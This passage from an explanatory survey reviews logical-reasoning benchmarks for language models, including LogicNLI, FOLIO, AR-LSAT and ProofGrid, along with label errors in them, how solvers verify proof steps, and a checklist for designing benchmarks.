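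RuleTaker uses only a few kinds of rule. Tian, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnosing the First-Order Logical Reasoning Ability Through LogicNLI*, wanted more variety, including "either … or", "someone" and "is equivalent to". In one of their items, the premises say that Harold is distinct, that if anyone is distinct, Alan is grieving, that Harold is alive exactly when Alan is grieving, and that nobody who is alive is grieving. It follows that Alan is grieving, so Harold is alive and therefore not grieving. This contradicts the hypothesis that Harold is grieving.

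LogicNLI also adds a fourth label, "paradox", for statements that the premises both prove and refute. The label is meant to require a model to find two lines of reasoning. In standard logic, though, inconsistent premises prove everything, so every hypothesis would be a paradox. LogicNLI allows only reasoning from a rule's condition to its result, which can limit the inconsistency to one statement.

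LogicNLI's main set has 20,000 problems, each with 24 facts and rules, and they are hard for people. Students scored 77.5% on a sample of 500, even though Tian and colleagues counted an answer as correct if any one student got it right. A fine-tuned RoBERTa scored 68.3%, where guessing gives 25%. In a separate test, the researchers removed some of the irrelevant sentences, then trained and tested a model at each length. RoBERTa scored 90.7% with ten sentences, so irrelevant text caused much of its difficulty with 24.

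Generated problems have labels that are certain to be correct, but their language is unnatural. Nobody outside a logic exercise would write that Harold being alive is equivalent to Alan being grieving. The problems can also contain statistical shortcuts, like those that led BERT to wrong answers on the rules about Alice.

### Written texts and exam questions

FOLIO is an attempt to combine natural wording with formal logic. Computer science students and researchers wrote the problems by hand and added a first-order formula for every sentence to ensure that the conclusions follow from the premises (*FOLIO*, 2022). According to *FOL2NS* (2026), the dataset has 1,430 examples based on 487 short stories, with a vocabulary of 4,351 words.

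The sentences are still somewhat stiff. For example, Arkoudas and Batzoglou quote a problem whose conclusion is "Sea eel is an eel". The first five premises are that all eels are fish, no fish are plants, everything is either a plant or an animal, nothing that breathes is paper, and all animals breathe. The sixth is that if a sea eel is either an eel or a plant, then it is an eel or an animal.

The correct label is neutral. If a sea eel were a plant, the last premise would make it an eel or an animal, but the other premises rule out a plant being either. It is therefore an animal, though the premises don't settle whether it is an eel. A model that answers from general knowledge gets the label wrong, because the conclusion sounds true by definition.

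Exam questions have more natural wording and pose harder problems. AR-LSAT, LogiQA and ReClor take their questions from exams written for people and their labels from the answer keys. Tian and colleagues object that a low score on LogiQA or ReClor doesn't show that a model is bad at logic, because the questions also require common sense and subject knowledge. Neither dataset includes proofs that would show where a model went wrong. As with ConTRoL, models may also have seen the questions in training.

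| | Generated rules | Written texts with formulas | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | RuleTaker, ProofWriter, LogicNLI | FOLIO | AR-LSAT, LogiQA, ReClor |
| Size | 20,000 in LogicNLI's main set; more cost little | 1,430 | 230 in AR-LSAT's test set |
| Depth | Chosen in advance; up to 10 steps in LogicNLI's extra tests | Varies; about four steps in the human proofs that Ansari and Liza checked | Not recorded |
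| Source of labels | The program that generated the item | People, with formulas that a solver can check | The answer key |
| Main cost | Artificial language and statistical shortcuts | Errors in translation | No proof of the answer, and other skills mixed in |

### Wrong labels in AR-LSAT and FOLIO

Ni and colleagues corrected the answers to eight of the 230 questions in AR-LSAT's public test set and removed another question that didn't match its passage, so 3.9% of the items were faulty. Seven of the eight corrected questions have identifiers from the same exam. An error in copying that exam's answer key would explain this better than seven separate mistakes in logic.

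The nine faulty questions in the original test set leave little room to measure improvement once a model scores near the top. Kimi-K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, scored 220 out of 230 (95.65%) by writing out its reasoning in ordinary language. A perfect reasoner would be marked wrong on the eight mislabeled questions and could get the mismatched one right only by luck, so it would score 221 or 222, one or two more than Kimi.

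FOLIO has more errors. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, checked the 202 conclusions and 73 stories in its validation split by hand, counting each story as one item. Of these 275 items, 117 (42.5%) had at least one wrong formula. The rate per sentence is lower, because a story has about six sentences and counts as wrong if any one of its formulas is wrong. If errors were independent and equally likely in every sentence, the rate would be about 27%.

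They also corrected the labels of 17 conclusions (8.4%). When they ran a solver on the original formulas, its answer differed from the dataset's label 18% of the time, about twice the share of wrong labels. A mismatch therefore shows that an item has an error, but not whether the error is in the label or the formulas.

Ansari and Liza found a larger mismatch in the full dataset. Among 763 problems labelled true or false whose formulas a program could read, the formulas supported the label in only 409. In many of the others, the conclusion used a symbol that never appeared in the premises, or the same symbol was spelled two ways. The rate is probably higher partly because they left out problems labelled "uncertain". A broken formula usually prevents a proof rather than creating one, so the formulas for an uncertain problem often match its label by accident.

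### Why a valid formula can be a bad translation

A solver guarantees only what follows from the formulas it receives. To a solver, "Key" is an arbitrary name, so it can't notice that a formula about keys doesn't match a sentence about keys. Each of these formulas is grammatical and still wrong:

| Sentence | Formula | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who paid has a key. | ∀x (Paid(x) ∧ Key(x)) | It means that everyone paid and everyone has a key. |
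| Bob is a businessman. | BusinessPerson(bob) | It allows Bob to be a businesswoman. |
| Wildfeed is a program. | Program(wildfeed) | The premise treats "Wildfeed" as a property, not a thing, so the solver sees two unrelated symbols. |

(The first formula is an invented example, with ∧ for "and". The others are from problems that Ansari and Liza discuss.)

Other sentences have no single correct translation. "Every student read a book" may or may not mean that they all read the same one. Brunello and colleagues judged 17.8% of FOLIO's items ambiguous, meaning that they had at least two defensible formulas that aren't equivalent. The two reviewers initially disagreed about ambiguity on 10.2% of the items and about the correctness of the formulas on 9.1%, so their counts involve some judgment.

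Experiments on AR-LSAT show that a translation that runs is often wrong. Ni and colleagues had GPT-4o turn each question into a solver program and repair any program that crashed. With no repairs, 87.8% of the programs ran and 36.1% of the answers were right. With up to three rounds of repair, 97.8% of the programs ran, but only 36.5% of the answers were right. Two rounds did better, with 45.7% right. Most of the programs that ran evidently misrepresented the question.

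Their remedy relies on every exam question having exactly one right option. They generate 20 programs per question, discard any that allow no option or more than one, and take a vote among the rest. With GPT-4, discarding those programs raised accuracy from 45.1% to 78.4%. When at least one program remained, the final answer was still wrong about 15% of the time, because a mistranslated program can also allow a single option that is wrong.

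### Checking human proofs

A dataset that includes proofs lets researchers score a model's reasoning as well as its answer. P-FOLIO, published in 2024, adds step-by-step derivations in ordinary English to FOLIO's problems. Each step states a conclusion and cites the premises or earlier steps it relies on.

Ansari and Liza tested whether those proofs are sound. They kept the 386 problems whose formulas could be used as published and supported the label. The language model o3-mini translated each proof step into a formula, with instructions not to correct mistakes. Z3 then checked whether the step followed from the premises and earlier steps it cited.

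Only 202 of the 386 proofs (52.3%) passed. This sounds as if people reason badly, but the details are kinder to them. Z3 checked 1,305 steps and rejected 230, for these reasons:

| Why the step failed | Steps |
|---|---|
| It follows from the full premises, but not from what the writer cited | 191 |
| The writer reasoned wrongly | 21 |
| o3-mini mistranslated the step | 11 |
| FOLIO's own formula was wrong | 7 |

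Most failures were incomplete citations. In one proof, the writer concludes that some German politician belonged to two parliaments, citing the premise about Heinrich Schmidt's memberships but leaving out the premise that he was a German politician, which a reader would hardly notice. The 21 real errors in reasoning make up 1.6% of the checked steps.

One of these errors concerns a song by Harry Styles. The premise is that the song is not all three of these things: classical music, something Max listens to, and from the 12th century. The writer concludes, among other things, that it is not from the 12th century. That is true, but it doesn't follow, because a 12th-century song that isn't classical music would also fit the premise. The writer probably relied on a known fact without noticing. People and models often rely on prior knowledge in this way when a conclusion is believable.

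A step may also pass with a faulty translation. Ansari and Liza checked 50 passed steps by hand and found that 46 were translated faithfully. Human proofs are useful examples, but a benchmark shouldn't penalize a model just because its proof differs from them.

### Proofs without translation

Arkoudas and Batzoglou avoid translation errors by leaving out natural language. Their benchmark, ProofGrid, gives a model formulas and a proof language simple enough to explain in a prompt. The model must write proofs, find errors in them, or fill in missing parts, and a program checks every step. The symbols have no meaning outside the problem, so remembered facts don't help.

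Scores on this kind of test vary far more than scores on final answers. On MATH 500, which checks only the final answers to mathematics problems, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek 3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 87.6% and 91.5%. On one of ProofGrid's proof-writing tasks, they scored 35%, 49% and 94%. Having to write a proof may not explain the whole difference, because MATH 500 also has more familiar content. On a harder proof-writing task, OpenAI's o3 scored 22% and the smaller o4-mini scored 6%. Most of these models are from 2025, so the scores don't show what the best systems can do now.

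A low score could reflect clumsiness with the notation rather than poor reasoning. To separate the two, ProofGrid's checker tolerates small errors of form and looks for the first real error. Arkoudas and Batzoglou report that leading models often plan a proof well and then make a mistake carrying it out. The models also often reject their own faulty step when given it in isolation, so they are apparently able to avoid the mistake but don't do so consistently.

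ProofGrid can't show whether a model would extract the right premises from a contract or a witness statement. A test of that skill would need steps written in ordinary language, which brings back the problem of translation.

### Right answers and verified steps

LogicTrack, the system with which Hu and colleagues compared models on e-SNLI and ProofWriter, checks reasoning in ordinary language. It splits each step into the facts used, any background assumptions, and the conclusion. A language model translates these into formulas, and a solver tests whether the conclusion follows. The table shows results for models reasoning on their own, before LogicTrack asks for any corrections:

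| Model | Dataset | Right answers | Steps not verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | FOLIO | 79.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 | PrOntoQA | 99.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | FOLIO | 71.7% | 38.8% |
| GPT-5-nano | ProofWriter | 100% | 24.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | FOLIO | 69.0% | 34.7% |

Gemini answered nearly four in five FOLIO problems correctly, but the solver verified only a quarter of its steps. The other steps were not necessarily invalid, because a step also counts as unverified if the translation fails or the solver can't determine whether it is valid. PrOntoQA's problems are simple and generated, and a model could hardly get 99% of them right if most of its steps were wrong.

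Gemini's results after correction also suggest that the two measures are partly independent. LogicTrack makes a model redo any step that fails. On FOLIO, this cut Gemini's unverified steps from 75.6% to 27.8%, but its accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.6%. The corrections seem to have made its steps easier for the solver to check without improving its conclusions. In contrast, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on ProofWriter rose from 54.3% to 79.9%, so the corrections can fix real errors in weaker models.

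In *Prove What You Can*, Canoğlu and Qara (2026) report far higher rates of valid steps. They tested five recent models, including DeepSeek V4 Flash and Grok 4.3, on four datasets. A theorem prover confirmed 93% of the steps on the three datasets with open-world labels, and 85% on FOLIO alone. The models had to list each step with the premises it used, which makes the steps easier to check than free-form reasoning. The share of steps counted as valid therefore depends heavily on how researchers ask for them.

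Even in this format, the prover rejected 2.8% of good steps that applied a single "if … then" rule and more than 20% of good steps that combined several inferences or only reworded a premise.

### Combining a prover with a language model

Canoğlu and Qara use the checked steps to improve the answers. Their hybrid system works in three stages:

1. A language model writes a proof and answers "true", "false" or "uncertain".
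2. The prover checks each step separately and keeps the ones it can confirm.
3. If the model answered "uncertain", the prover tries to prove the hypothesis, and then its negation, from the premises and the confirmed steps. If it succeeds, the system changes the answer.

The system accepts "true" and "false" answers as they are, because the models seldom chose the opposite of the right label. They usually erred by answering "uncertain" when the premises settled the question. They did this on 47% of such problems in ProverQA's hard set, where proofs take six to nine steps. Most of the steps they wrote were valid, but the models stopped before finishing the proof.

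| Average of five models | FOLIO | ProverQA |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, reasoning in ordinary language | 80.9% | 65.0% |
| Logic-LM, which translates the whole problem at once | 83.1% | 73.9% |
| Hybrid system | 88.4% | 78.8% |

In 2022, the best public model scored only 53.1% on part of FOLIO. Averaged over the models, the hybrid system's lead over every rival on these two datasets is too large to be due to chance. On ProofWriter, whose template sentences are easy to translate, translating the whole problem at once worked just as well.

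Across all four datasets, the third stage changed 378 answers. It corrected 326, made 19 right answers wrong, and replaced one wrong answer with another in 33 cases. Of the 52 wrong changes, 41 came from contradictory formulas. The system had no check for consistent premises like the one Ansari and Liza use.

With the hybrid system, all five models score between 87.4% and 89.0% on FOLIO, surprisingly close for such different models. Wrong labels may partly explain this. The test left out 22 examples that earlier researchers had found faulty, but it may still include some of the wrong labels that Brunello and colleagues corrected.

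### Long proofs and hidden reasoning

The clearest evidence that AI can reason at length comes from mathematics. Scott Aaronson's "The Mathocalypse" (October 2026) describes several AI-generated proofs that OpenAI released that month. One settles the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions, and comes with a formal version for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. If so, the model can't simply have reproduced it from memory.

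None of this evidence depends on NLI scores. A poor score on SNLI or MultiNLI would not cast doubt on the proof, because a program can check its steps directly. But the proof doesn't show that every model can reason this way, or that models capable of such reasoning will read everyday passages correctly.

A model that shows no steps may still have reasoned. On QASC, a set of science questions, Hu and colleagues' version of Qwen2.5-7B gave only its answers. The solver had no steps to check, so the model scored zero for verified reasoning, although 87.7% of its answers were right. Those answers could reflect memory, shortcuts or unwritten inference, and the test can't distinguish between these. Vompa and Tammet's networks solved some deduction problems equally well with and without written steps, which shows that unwritten inference is possible.

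A valid written proof shows that the conclusion follows, but the model may have reached its answer in another way and written the proof afterwards. Canoğlu and Qara therefore don't claim that their confirmed steps reveal a model's internal reasoning. To test reasoning that a model doesn't write down, researchers have to change the problem and see whether the answer changes as it should.

### A checklist for a passage-level benchmark

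A benchmark of multi-step reasoning over passages should meet six conditions:

1. A solver has proved every label. It has tested both the hypothesis and its negation, and confirmed that the premises are consistent. Somebody who knows logic has compared each formula with its sentence and removed ambiguous items.
2. The premises are necessary. Deleting any premise that the intended proof uses makes an entailment or contradiction neutral. With formulas available, a solver can test this automatically.
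3. Surface cues are balanced across the labels. Negations, sentence lengths and numbers of rules are about equally common for each label, and a classifier trained on the dataset's own hypotheses does no better than chance. Some test items come from a different generator or different writers.
4. Proof depth varies separately from length. The benchmark reports accuracy for each depth, and adds irrelevant sentences to short proofs so that a long passage doesn't always mean a long proof.
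5. The content is unfamiliar. The passages use invented people and places, and some valid conclusions are implausible, so that memory and common sense don't give the answer away.
6. A program checks the steps as well as the answer. It accepts any valid proof, not only one that matches a human example, and reports steps it couldn't translate separately from steps it found to be invalid.
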